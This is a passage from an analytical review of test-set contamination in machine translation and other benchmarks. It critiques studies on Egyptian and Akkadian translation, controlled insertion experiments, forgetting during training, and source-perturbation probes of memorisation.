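English could provide a useful control, because the test sentences also have English translations and only 1 of the 50 English targets occurs in the training data. The models scored between 11.5 and 18.8 BLEU when translating into English, and Toutou and colleagues take this as confirmation that contamination had raised the German scores. But they also say they used the 18,669 German pairs for all fine-tuning. If so, the models they trained saw no examples of hieroglyphs translated into English and would have scored poorly anyway. Even if the original script also used the English data, there was much less of it, since at most 5,933 of the 61,330 training entries lack a German target.

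Splitting the English results into the 16 sentences with repeated German targets and the other 34 would be more informative. The English references for the 16 are almost all new, so recalling a stored target could hardly help. If the models still did much better on the 16, the reason would be that those sentences are easier. But with scores this low, a model might fail on both groups, so the test would work better with a model trained properly on English.

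### What the retrieval baselines measure

A retrieval baseline is a program that looks up a stored translation instead of producing one. Comparing a model with such a program can show whether the model does more than retrieve, but the result depends on what the program uses for its search.

One of Toutou and colleagues' baselines receives the correct German translation of the test item, searches the training targets for the closest match and copies it. It scored 81.8 BLEU on the 16 contaminated items, presumably falling short of 100 because a longer training sentence can contain the whole formula and match just as well. Another baseline searches by the hieroglyphic source, as a real lookup program would have to, and copies the German translation of the most similar training source. It scored 22.0 on the same items.

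The 59.8-point gap between the two baselines shows that the answers were in the training data, and that a search using the answer finds them more easily than a search using only the question. Toutou and colleagues interpret the gap as a direct measure of how much target memorisation contributes, but the comparison didn't include a translation model. A translation model never receives the answer, so a score close to 81.8 doesn't show that it reproduced one from memory.

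The baseline's score of 22.0 is more informative, because a model that only returned the translation of the most similar training source would presumably score about as low. The five models scored between 60.3 and 83.8, so they must have used the source more effectively, unless the baseline's source embeddings were poor, which is quite possible for Gardiner codes.

The models also had to choose among 15,842 distinct German targets. Even "Werde gekocht", which appears 87 times, makes up less than half a percent of the training pairs, so a model that ignored the hieroglyphs would rarely produce it for the right source text. The models probably recognise some signs in the source and then produce a familiar German phrase. They may have learned to translate a formula, or a few signs may trigger a stored sentence, as the opening words did in the Peru example.

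Items with exact target matches had an average source overlap of 0.883 with the training data, compared with 0.543 for the clean items. This difference also doesn't show whether a model learned to translate, because the model could use a nearly identical Egyptian phrase in its training data either to learn how the phrase translates or to retrieve the stored answer.

Toutou and colleagues emphasise the 10 targets that have a training copy with a very different source. But these targets may also have training copies with similar sources, and the high average suggests that most do. The exception is "Werde fein zerrieben", whose source shares nothing with any training source by their measure. A correct translation of it by a model would be very interesting. They call this example a direct demonstration of memorisation, but their evidence is that the German target occurs in the training data,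 which is true whatever the models output.

### Retraining without the test documents

Toutou and colleagues also tried to remove the contamination. They deleted every training pair that came from the 33 test documents, which removed 28.4% of the data, and continued training the Conservative model on the remaining 13,365 pairs.

| Items | Conservative model | After further training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
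| 16 exact matches | 77.9 | 73.3 | −4.6 |
| 9 soft matches | 35.3 | 30.7 | −4.6 |
| 25 others | 39.6 | 40.3 | +0.7 |

They attribute the small drop on exact matches to 8 of the 16 targets still occurring in other documents. That is surely part of the reason, but the Conservative model had already trained on the sentences they removed, so the experiment measured how much it forgot, not how well it would do without having seen them. It also had little chance to forget, because the learning rate was less than a third of the original and the version with the best validation score came after only 300 further steps. Choosing by validation score favours a version that retains the formulas, since nearly a third of the validation targets overlap with the original training data.

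Eight of the exact targets disappeared from the training data and eight stayed, so a larger drop in score on the missing eight would suggest an effect of exposure. Toutou and colleagues report only the combined score.

A better experiment would start with copies of the original M2M-100, which had not seen any Egyptian, and train them in three groups. The first group would train on all 18,669 pairs. The second would train on the same data without any pair whose German target matches one of the 16, ignoring differences in brackets and punctuation. Other sentences with the same verbs would stay in, so that the model could still learn the vocabulary. The third group would train on the full data minus the same number of unrelated pairs, to control for the effect of having less data.

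If the models without the formulas still scored around 78 on the 16 items, exposure would have contributed almost nothing to the gap. A score near 40 would mean that it had contributed most of it. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds, because the result from a single pair of runs could be misleading. The released model and the one trained with the original script differ by 17.2 points on these items despite having the same settings.

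Even a large drop could have two causes. A model trained without the formula might not know what the Egyptian phrase means, or it might know but choose different German words. To tell these apart, the researchers could keep the Egyptian sources in the training data and reword their German targets, for example from "Werde gekocht" to "Man soll es kochen" ("one should cook it"). An Egyptologist could then judge the retrained model's translations by meaning. If they were correct but BLEU had fallen, the original score would have depended on memorised wording, not on knowledge that the retrained model lacked. Toutou and colleagues have already trained four models on this small dataset, so this experiment should be feasible.

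Without it, the study still shows that nearly a third of the test targets were in the training data, that all five models did much better on those items, and that the released model scores below 61.5 on the released test. It also shows that splitting by document would have left half of the exact matches in place. It does not show how much of the difference in scores between those items and the rest is due to memorisation.

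### The proposed splitting protocol

For future datasets, Toutou and colleagues propose assigning whole source texts, instead of single sentences, to training or testing. Developers should then limit repeated targets by capping how often each occurs or by grouping similar ones and dropping the extras. They should balance the genres and finally check that no test target occurs in the training data.

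The final check matters most, because a cap can still leave one copy in the training data, which is enough for overlap. Exact matching is also lenient for formulas. It would allow "Werde fein zermahlen" in the training data when "Werde fein zerrieben" was in the test data, and a model could learn most of the German test sentence from that.

The protocol also lets developers decide whether to remove the formulas from the training data or the test set. Removing them from the training data tests whether the model can translate formulas it hasn't seen, but makes it less useful for reading medical papyri. Developers can avoid this by removing them from the test set instead, but the score then measures only how well the model translates the less formulaic parts of a text. Toutou and colleagues recommend reporting results for the contaminated and clean subsets separately, which seems best when formulas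 make up much of what people will translate.

They have released the 34 clean items as a new test set and describe scores on it as an upper bound on true generalisation, since some shared phrases remain. Those phrases can inflate a score, but the clean score would still understate the ability of a model that could have translated the formulas without seeing them. The test is also too small to separate similar systems. The Conservative model's interval runs from 25.0 to 50.9 and includes the clean scores of all the other models.

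### Akkadian and other languages with few texts

Toutou and colleagues suggest that datasets for Akkadian, Latin and Greek need the same check. Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia, is an obvious candidate because several groups have trained translation models on the same collections, and no one appears to have published a check of them.

Gutherz, Gordin and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Akkadian to English with neural machine translation*, used 8,056 tablets, more than a third of them royal inscriptions. They made sure that no text appeared twice, then randomly assigned 90% of the sentences to training and 5% each to validation and testing. Removing duplicate texts still leaves royal titles and omen phrases that recur in different texts, and splitting by sentence puts lines from the same tablet in both the training and evaluation data. The researchers note that formulaic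 genres translate better.

They did include a fairer retrieval baseline, a translation memory, which reuses stored translations. It scored 23.5 BLEU on transliterated input and 27.1 on cuneiform signs, while their model scored 37.5 and 36.5. The model was clearly doing more than reusing old translations, but the baseline's scores are high enough to suggest a lot of repetition between the training and test data. The overall scores don't show how the model did on sentences without a close match in the training data.

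An expert also judged some of the translations from transliteration. The expert found 14 of 32 translations usable (44%) for sentences from the test set, and 16 of 50 (32%) for sentences that the team had taken from texts published by specialists. The difference is in the direction we would expect from contamination, but the samples are small and the team chose them in different ways.

The team then tested the model on five whole texts, three of them unpublished and two published only with a German translation. Only one of the model's translations was usable. Length was a large part of the problem. When the team divided one of the failed texts into 19 lines, the model translated 14 of them well. In its translation of an astrological omen, the model mixed in vocabulary from omens that priests read in animal entrails. The researchers attribute such errors to the training data, and here the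 model seems to have reproduced a familiar formula instead of translating the source.

Later projects have kept similar splits. Digital Pasts, a research lab that includes some of the team, describes the same sentence split in the data for a shared task. Nehme, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Akkadian Transliterations to English with Transfer Learning*, divided 20,000 lines from the same collections in the same proportions and reported 34.1 BLEU. Jones and Mitkov (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Transformers in Translating Low-Resource Languages through Akkadian*, tested on a tenth of their 95,629 samples, and their best model scored 47.8. They describe royal inscriptions as often shorter and much more repetitive than Akkadian love poetry. None of these researchers describes comparing the test translations with the training data when setting up the splits.

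*TabletCraft* (Wang, 2026), published a few months after the Egyptian study, reports the highest of these scores, 49.1 BLEU from Akkadian to English. The score was measured on 2,812 validation sentences, mostly royal inscriptions, again without an overlap check. Wang had added about 7,500 pairs from other sources to the training data, which gave test phrases more chances to appear there. Wang also warns that models trained on royal inscriptions do markedly worse on merchants' letters, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model translates Akkadian in general.

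*LogogramNLP* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that includes translation from Egyptian, Akkadian and Old Chinese. Toutou and colleagues cite it as another project without a contamination audit.

*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) does report a check of this kind, for a system for Nheengatu, a living Amazonian language with few written sources. One of its tests had no source or target sentence in common with the training data. Yet 23 of the 371 test targets shared an 8-gram with the training data, because different versions of the same traditional stories occur in both a dictionary and a grammatically annotated collection. Those 23 items scored 80.5 and the rest scored 62.1, while the whole test scored 64.5.

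Dropping the 23 items therefore lowers the score by 2.4 points, from 64.5 to 62.1, about twice the drop expected from their 6% share. Unlike the Egyptian formulas, the flagged sentences are probably longer than average. The developers report both scores and treat the lower one as the conservative figure.

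## Experiments that put test sentences into training on purpose

Toutou and colleagues could not tell how much of their Egyptian scores came from memorisation and how much from easy sentences, because they had no model that had never seen the repeated formulas. Other researchers avoid this problem by creating the contamination themselves. They train one model with the test items and another without them, as is done to measure counterfactual memorisation, and score both on the whole test. The difference between the scores is the inflation caused by contamination. Sentence difficulty cancels out because both models are scored on the same sentences.

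A speech recognition study shows why these experiments are worth the effort. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found that the Pile, a public training corpus, contains nearly two-thirds of the evaluation sentences in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Language models trained on the Pile gave those sentences slightly higher probabilities than the rest. But so did simple n-gram models that had seen neither group, so the leaked sentences were probably more predictable to begin with. To measure the effect of exposure, the researchers had to train new models with and without the LibriSpeech books.

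### Inserting WMT sentences into a language model's training data

Kocyigit and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on translation. Their training data contained 325 billion tokens, with 60% from English text, 35% from text in other languages and 5% from parallel text.

Before training, the researchers removed any test item that was already in the training data. They looked for 8-token sequences that a test item shared with the training data, extended each match as far as it would go, and flagged the item if its longest match covered more than 70% of either the source or the target text.

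Next they trained two baseline models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the clean data. Training a new model from scratch for every condition would have taken too much compute, so they branched from the baselines. They took a checkpoint saved partway through training, replaced a few of the upcoming training examples with test items, and continued training to the end. Each branch started from the same parameters as its baseline at that checkpoint and, apart from the replaced examples, was trained on the same data in the same order. Branching cut the total compute by more than half.

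The inserted items came from the WMT 2023 test sets for ten translation directions. Some branches received only the sources, some only the targets, and some both together in the prompt format later used for testing. The model saw 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item. The copies appeared 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or were spread evenly between the 30% and 90% points.

The table gives the average change in BLEU over the ten directions when the copies came at the 90% point, calculated from the scores for each direction.

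| Model and inserted text | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, source only | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 8B, target only | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 8B, pairs | 2.3 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| 1B, pairs | 1.1 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Across all conditions, pairs raised the score by up to 30 points for the 8B model and about 9 for the 1B model. On average, the effect was 2.5 times as large for the 8B model.

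That ratio may not be purely an effect of model size. The Chinchilla rule of thumb, named after the model that popularised it, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the 1B model and about twice the amount for the 8B model. The smaller model therefore saw much more other text per parameter, which could also have weakened its memory of the test items.

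Adding only the source sentences made no consistent difference. The effect on individual translation directions ranged from −1.9 to +1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these comparisons. Adding only the target sentences helped a little at 100 copies. The largest gain was 3.4 points, for English to Czech, far less than the 22 points from adding sentence pairs in the same direction.

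Test sets often store the two languages in separate files, so Kocyigit and colleagues also inserted the two sides as separate, unlabelled texts. Adding one copy of each raised scores more than adding the target alone. The gain was larger when both texts fell in the same training batch, but still smaller than the gain from a prompted pair. A model can evidently connect the two sides to some extent without seeing them together as a translation.

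The researchers also inserted FLORES pairs from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba into English, having deliberately kept these three languages out of the training data otherwise. Even with 100 copies, the 8B model's final BLEU scores stayed below 2. The model handled English well, so it should have been able to store the references. Presumably it could not distinguish the unfamiliar source sentences well enough to recall the right reference. This result shows a limit on the effect of contamination only for languages in which a model has almost no ability, and only at the sizes tested.

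### Separating recall from better translation

Professional translations are good training data, so a model that trains on the WMT 2023 pairs may become a better translator as well as storing the answers. To separate the two effects, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested every model on WMT 2024, which they had not inserted. They subtracted the improvement on the unseen set from the improvement on the inserted one:

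recall = (contaminated − baseline on WMT 2023) − (contaminated − baseline on WMT 2024)

The next table applies this to the 8B model with pairs inserted at the 90% point. It averages over four of the five directions the researchers tested in both years: English to German, English to Russian, English to Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian.

| Copies | Gain on WMT 2023 | Gain on WMT 2024 | Difference |
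|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 2.7 | 13.3 |

With one copy of the inserted sentences in training, about two-thirds of the gain also appeared on sentences the model had never seen. For English to Russian, the unseen set improved more than the inserted one. Further copies barely helped on unseen sentences but kept raising the score on the inserted ones, which is what recall would produce. Across all conditions, the difference reached 26 points.

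The subtraction is valid only if better translation would add the same number of BLEU points on the 2023 and 2024 sets. It might add more on one than on the other, because the sets differ. For English to German, the baseline scored 31.0 on the 2023 set and 24.0 on the 2024 set. The subtraction also counts it as recall when inserted sentences help the model translate other sentences from the same article. Inserting a random half of the 2023 sentences and testing on the other half would give a closer control.

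Kocyigit and colleagues used only one random initialisation and one ordering of the data, and they warn that scores for individual translation directions varied from one checkpoint to the next. This variation is much too small to explain differences of 10 points or more, but it makes the single-copy results uncertain. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a design that deals with both problems on a much smaller model. It uses five training seeds, each with one contaminated run and one clean run that are otherwise identical, and some items from the same benchmark are held out of both. For each seed, it takes the score gap between inserted and held-out items in the contaminated run and subtracts the gap between the same items in the clean run.

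### Storing an answer without using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022) had already used randomly held-out items in *Data Contamination*, an early controlled study of contamination. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with a random part of the labelled sentences from each classification test, and kept the rest out. They then fine-tuned the model on the ordinary training examples for the task.

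These experiments were designed to distinguish memorisation from exploitation. Memorisation was measured before fine-tuning, as how much more often the model filled in the correct label for seen items than for unseen ones. Exploitation was how much more accurate the model was on seen items in the task itself after fine-tuning. With 200 copies of a sentiment test, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. In another run, with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15 points but exploitation was below 1.

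The speech study found a similar split. Tseng and colleagues trained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on books containing LibriSpeech sentences, then built speech recognisers on top of them. Contamination raised the probabilities the models gave to the leaked sentences, much more than adding other books did. But the recognisers hardly benefited from the leak. In one of the four evaluation sets, the 6.9B system's word error rate, averaged over five seeds, fell from 3.94% to 3.50% on leaked sentences and from 3.96% to 3.61% on sentences that had not leaked. The drop was less than 0.1 points larger on the leaked sentences.

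A speech recogniser gets most of the information it needs from the audio, so a memorised transcript helps it little. The same may be true of a strong translation model that has seen only the target side of a test set. A higher probability for the reference is therefore good evidence that the model has seen it, but a poor guide to how much the BLEU score has risen.

### Copies of a mathematics test

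In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a task that, like translation, requires the model to write a long answer. They inserted up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters.

With 10 copies or fewer of the test problems in training, the models did about as badly as models trained without them. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply and the models solved nearly every problem. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of the new versions. The models had stored solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply elsewhere. However, models this small could hardly solve any problems without contamination either, so the result is weak evidence of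 what a more capable model might learn from the same copies.

The amounts of test data added were also very large. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One hundred copies therefore made up a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's. Even 2% is far more than one would expect from an accidental leak.

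A single copy did have a clear effect on the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve for each number of copies R, with C as the amount of computation used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E(R) is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The estimated floor was 3.594 without contamination (an average probability of about 3% per token) and 0.0347 with 316 copies (about 97%). Almost all the models trained on at least one copy had a loss below the floor estimated without contamination.

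Training on a single copy of the test set brought the loss below the estimated minimum for clean data, however much computation was used. But that minimum is extrapolated from five small models trained on web text, and a larger model trained on more mathematics could probably get below it without seeing the test. The lower loss from a single copy also did not lead to correct answers, much as BERT could memorise a label without exploiting it.

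Reciting a long solution is difficult because one wrong token can lead the model away from the stored text. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.99 will complete 37% of 100-token solutions but 2% of 400-token ones. In the most contaminated models, the loss fell so quickly through a solution that the total risk of a wrong token stayed bounded, and length made little difference as long as the model always chose its most probable token.

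Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using high temperatures to expose memorisation. This seems less promising for translation, because a typical sentence has a few dozen tokens and a model could often recite it even with some randomness, and because genuine translations also get worse at high temperatures.

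### How quickly models forget

When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted 100 copies of the German-to-English pairs early in training, the 8B model's score jumped to about 70 BLEU. About 100,000 training steps later, it had dropped to about 40, only around 6 points above the baseline. Inserting the copies later produced a smaller jump but a higher final score. Spreading them evenly through training gave the highest final score, which is worrying because developers usually shuffle their data, and this tends to spread out accidental copies too.

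Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured forgetting on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They randomly assigned questions to be held out or repeated up to 144 times in the training data. With 7 billion tokens of training data, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. The gain shrank as training data increased. For the smaller model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

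They also inserted all the copies within a short period and then continued with fresh text. After training on another five times the Chinchilla amount of data, even questions that the small model had seen 144 times had no advantage. This required fresh text. When the researchers kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) attributes the forgetting of repeated sequences to other training data, which pushes the parameters in conflicting directions.

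Spread-out copies also lasted better in *Train Once, Answer All*. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) distributed benchmark questions evenly through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. By the end of training, four copies of each question raised the score by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

Larger models also forget, but only after training on more data. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open language model, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. A model about a sixth of the size followed almost the same forgetting curve on about a sixth as many tokens.

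For models too large to retrain, they made a rough estimate from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, the share of an early update that remains after T steps is:

share remaining = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

If γλ stays at 0.00001, 37% of the update remains after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000. In the small model, forgetting was always faster than this formula predicts. On that basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

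This is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't cover the other 90%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than twice the Chinchilla amount for its size. The experiments in which the effect of contamination disappeared used much more data relative to model size.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied model size and corpus size separately. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times. The larger models memorised questions from fewer copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Accuracy on the held-out questions mostly did not improve, and on some tests it fell.

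In another set of 1B models, copies in the first quarter of training had no detectable effect by the end, while copies in the last quarter had more effect than the same number spread throughout training. A quarter of a training run is a long period, so the last-quarter copies were both recent and fairly spread out, which may explain the apparent conflict with the translation result.

Some results do not fit the general pattern. Tseng and colleagues found that the advantage of leaked sentences stayed about the same when they increased the training data from 15 billion to 60 billion tokens. Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation when they inserted items early, possibly because the learning rate was higher then. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* reports that scores rose and then fell as the number of copies increased to 20. Kocyigit and colleagues saw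 a similar fall in a few translation directions, though not on average.

### What later training brings back

Most developers train a language model further before releasing it, and this can change the effect of contamination. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four existing models of up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K mathematics test and the MBPP programming test into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same.

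The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, which did not include the test items. The contaminated version moved ahead again, by 2 to 4 points in most cases. It gained no such advantage on HumanEval or on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, the contaminated version did better on HumanEval and GSMPlus too, so it may have learned something generally useful from the inserted solutions.

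These differences are small. By the researchers' formula, if two models each solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the difference between them has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The starting models also came from Alibaba and Google, and outsiders cannot search their training data, which may already have included the tests. The agreement across most of the models is better evidence than any single difference.

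Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also have the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and raised it for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models usually improved on problems with changed numbers, so they were apparently learning the task while losing the stored solutions. These models had seen many more copies than the five that Kocyigit and Yildirim used, so they had more memorised material to lose. To measure how much contamination has inflated a released model's score, a developer therefore has to compare contaminated and clean versions after all training is finished.

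## Changing or removing the source to see whether the output depends on it

Comparing contaminated and clean versions of a model requires training both. Another test needs only one trained model and changes or removes the source text it is given. A translation should depend on its source, so if the score stays high after this change, it did not come from translating the source.

Suppose a researcher changes "Montag" (Monday) to "Freitag" (Friday) in the German sentence about the committee's final report. A model that translates will end its output with "friday", while a model that has stored the reference may still write "monday". The table shows how both outputs score against the original reference and against an updated one that has "friday".

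| Output for the altered source | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, updated reference |
|---|---|---|
| the committee will publish its final report on friday | 86.3 | 100 |
| the committee will publish its final report on monday | 100 | 86.3 |

If the source changes but the reference does not, reciting the memorised sentence scores higher than translating the new source correctly. The score of a model that translates correctly should therefore fall, so it is more useful to compare outputs against a reference updated to match the new source.

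Researchers can also reword the source or replace it with random noise. The expected result depends on whether the model translates, recalls a stored target or guesses from what is common in the target language.

| Change to the source | Translating | Recalling a stored target | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name or date | The new one appears | The old one may persist | Some common name or date appears |
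| New wording, same meaning | Same meaning, often in other words | The reference's exact wording may persist | Little change |
| Random noise | The score collapses | The score collapses, because nothing prompts the recall | Little change |

### A model fine-tuned on the test

Tan and colleagues ran several of these tests on Bloomz, whose developers had fine-tuned it on FLORES. Their control was Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with no reported training on FLORES. They scored both models on 997 sentences in 15 languages, in every translation direction.

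Bloomz's high FLORES scores did not carry over to other texts, as the table shows for translation from English. PMIndia and Mann-ki-Baat are collections of Indian government text and speech.

| Test set | Malayalam | Odia | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A competent translator would not drop from 88 BLEU to below 1 just because the other collections cover different subjects. Llama reached 30 to 40 BLEU in only a few translation directions, mostly between languages with plenty of training data.

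Bloomz's scores depended much more on the target language than on the source language. It scored close to zero when translating into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu, but got middling scores translating from them. When translating from Ewe and Maori, which it had not trained on, it still scored above 10 BLEU into a few languages, and higher than Llama. A model that can barely process Ewe should not be able to translate it, so Bloomz was probably recalling some target sentences from very slight cues in the source.

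### Rewording the source

FLORES has the same sentences in every language, which makes it easy to reword a source while keeping its meaning. For example, Tan and colleagues used Llama to translate the Portuguese version into Vietnamese, then used Bloomz to translate this new Vietnamese source into Tamil. They also used Llama to paraphrase the original Vietnamese directly.

| New Vietnamese source | Its BLEU against the original source | BLEU of Bloomz's Tamil output |
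|---|---|---|
| Translated from Portuguese | 30.8 | 79.4 |
| Paraphrased from the original | 62.6 | 62.2 |

The paraphrases shared far more wording with the original source than the translations did, but led the model to reproduce less of the stored Tamil. The other source languages showed the same pattern. Recall must therefore depend on something besides matching words, perhaps the details and their order, which a translation keeps but a paraphrase can change.

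Bloomz's high score on a reworded source is better explained by recall than by translation ability, because Bloomz could hardly translate other text into Tamil and a score of 79 requires much of the reference's exact wording. The same score from a good translator would be little evidence of recall, since a good translator should cope with new wording.

Sources that Llama translated from Assamese were further from the originals, at 10 to 20 BLEU, and Bloomz's Tamil scores fell to between 45 and 50 for the high-resource source languages. Some Odia, Kikuyu and Malayalam sources had almost no overlap with the originals, yet Bloomz still scored 20 to 60. Low overlap does not always mean lost meaning, especially in a language like Malayalam, where every different word ending lowers the BLEU score. But Llama badly garbled some translations. In Chinese, it turned a sentence about two astronauts at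 a safe distance from their thrusters into one about tea keeping a safe distance from telepaths.

When the new sources came from Bambara, which Llama could barely translate, Bloomz recalled very little. So recall needed a cue from the source. Tan and colleagues noticed that the garbled translations often kept the names, and therefore tested names directly.

### Replacing the names

About 640 of the FLORES sentences contained named entities, which included dates and numbers as well as people and places. The researchers used another language model, Aya, to invent replacements, and changed either one entity per sentence or all of them. In a sentence about a footballer, for instance, "Brazilian" became "Argentine", 53 matches became 78, and 24 goals became 19. They then scored the outputs against the original references in six widely used languages.

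| Model | BLEU lost with one entity replaced | BLEU lost with all replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz | 5 to 10 | 10 to 20 |
| Llama | about 5 | about 10, and up to 15 for some pairs |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the consistent drop makes entity replacement a potentially effective probe for memorisation. The control results count against this, because Llama's score fell too. A model that recited every reference perfectly would lose no points, while a model that translates the source faithfully would lose points whenever the source says "Argentine" and the reference says "Brazilian".

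Bloomz lost more points than Llama, but it also started from a higher score. A replaced name breaks every matching n-gram that contains it, and a high-scoring output has more of those. If Bloomz fell from 70 to 55 and Llama from 35 to 25, Llama would have lost the larger share of its score (29% against 21%). The position of the name also affects the size of the drop. In a nine-word sentence, one wrong word can lower BLEU by 40 points if it is in the middle, but by only 14 if it is at the end.

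It is a stronger sign if the model still produces the old output after the source changes. If the source gives 78 matches and the model writes 53, that number did not come from the source. A researcher could count how often the old and new entities appear in the output, or rescore all the output against updated references. Tan and colleagues report only BLEU against the original references, so a reader cannot tell whether Bloomz recited the old names, put new names into recited sentences, or stopped reciting.

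A model that outputs the original detail instead of the altered one may know the fact from elsewhere. One altered sentence said that Raymond Damadian discovered the basis of medical magnetic resonance imaging in 2022 instead of 1970. A model that writes 1970 may be correcting the date from general knowledge. The footballer's 53 matches are better evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to know that figure unless it has seen the test sentence, a translation of it or the article it came from. New names can also require different grammar around them, which changes more of the sentence than the researcher intended.

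### How one set of pairs contaminates other directions

Bloomz's developers did not specify which FLORES translation directions they trained it on, so its results could not show whether contamination spreads to unseen ones. To find out, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages, in both directions, until it had memorised many of them. They then tested it on directions it had not trained on, such as French to German.

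BLEU rose in most of the unseen directions, by up to 16 points, but fell from most source languages into Vietnamese and Swahili. COMET fell in every direction except into Maori and Xhosa, where Llama's scores were already so low that they could hardly get worse. Better translation should have raised both metrics. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced some references exactly, which raised BLEU, while its other translations got worse. Sentence-level scores could confirm this if they split into a group near 100 and a group below the original level.

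The gains were larger for translation into English than out of it, which Tan and colleagues take as further evidence of target-side memorisation. Repetition may explain part of the difference. English was paired with ten languages, so over the three passes through the data each English sentence was a target 30 times, while each sentence in another language was a target 3 times.

These results seem to conflict with the pretraining experiment in which 100 copies of the targets alone raised BLEU by only 1.4 points on average. The results probably differ because training on a target sentence y alone raises p(y), its probability as ordinary text, while translation uses p(y | x), its probability given the source x. A model may have stored y and still be unlikely to produce it when given x.

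Training on pairs raises p(y | x) directly, so the source becomes a cue for the stored target. Multilingual models tend to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, so a French source can cue a German target that the model learned paired with an English source. This would also explain why Bloomz recalled more from accurate back-translations than from garbled ones. The term "target-side memorisation" is slightly misleading on this account, because the model needs the pairs to learn the connection between source and target, even though it can later use it with other sources.

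Tan and colleagues did not study the mechanism, and the experiments differ in other ways. Their fine-tuning came at the end of training and used little besides the test pairs, while the pretraining experiment mixed its targets into 325 billion tokens of other text. A direct check would be to fine-tune one copy of Llama on the FLORES targets alone and another on the pairs, with the same number of exposures to each target.

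### Hiding the hands in sign language videos

For text, removing the source means deleting or replacing words. Video allows a finer test, because a researcher can hide one part of the signer and leave the rest. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, did this with six models that translate sign language into written text. They used Phoenix-2014T, which has about 7,100 training sentences from German television weather forecasts, and CSL-Daily, which has about 18,400 Chinese training sentences on everyday topics.

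Masking both hands left three of the six models with 80% to 83% of their BLEU scores on the weather forecasts. Masking only the face left all six with 53% to 68%. With both hands and the face masked, the five models trained without glosses (written labels for individual signs) still averaged 7.3 BLEU, nearly three times the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six models on the unmasked videos.

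The researchers also measured how much of each reference's content remained in the output. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the reference, then tried to answer them using only the system's output. The table gives the share of each system's original question-answering score that remained after each change.

| Change to the video | Weather forecasts | Everyday Chinese |
|---|---|---|
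| Hands masked | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face masked | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames in random order | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

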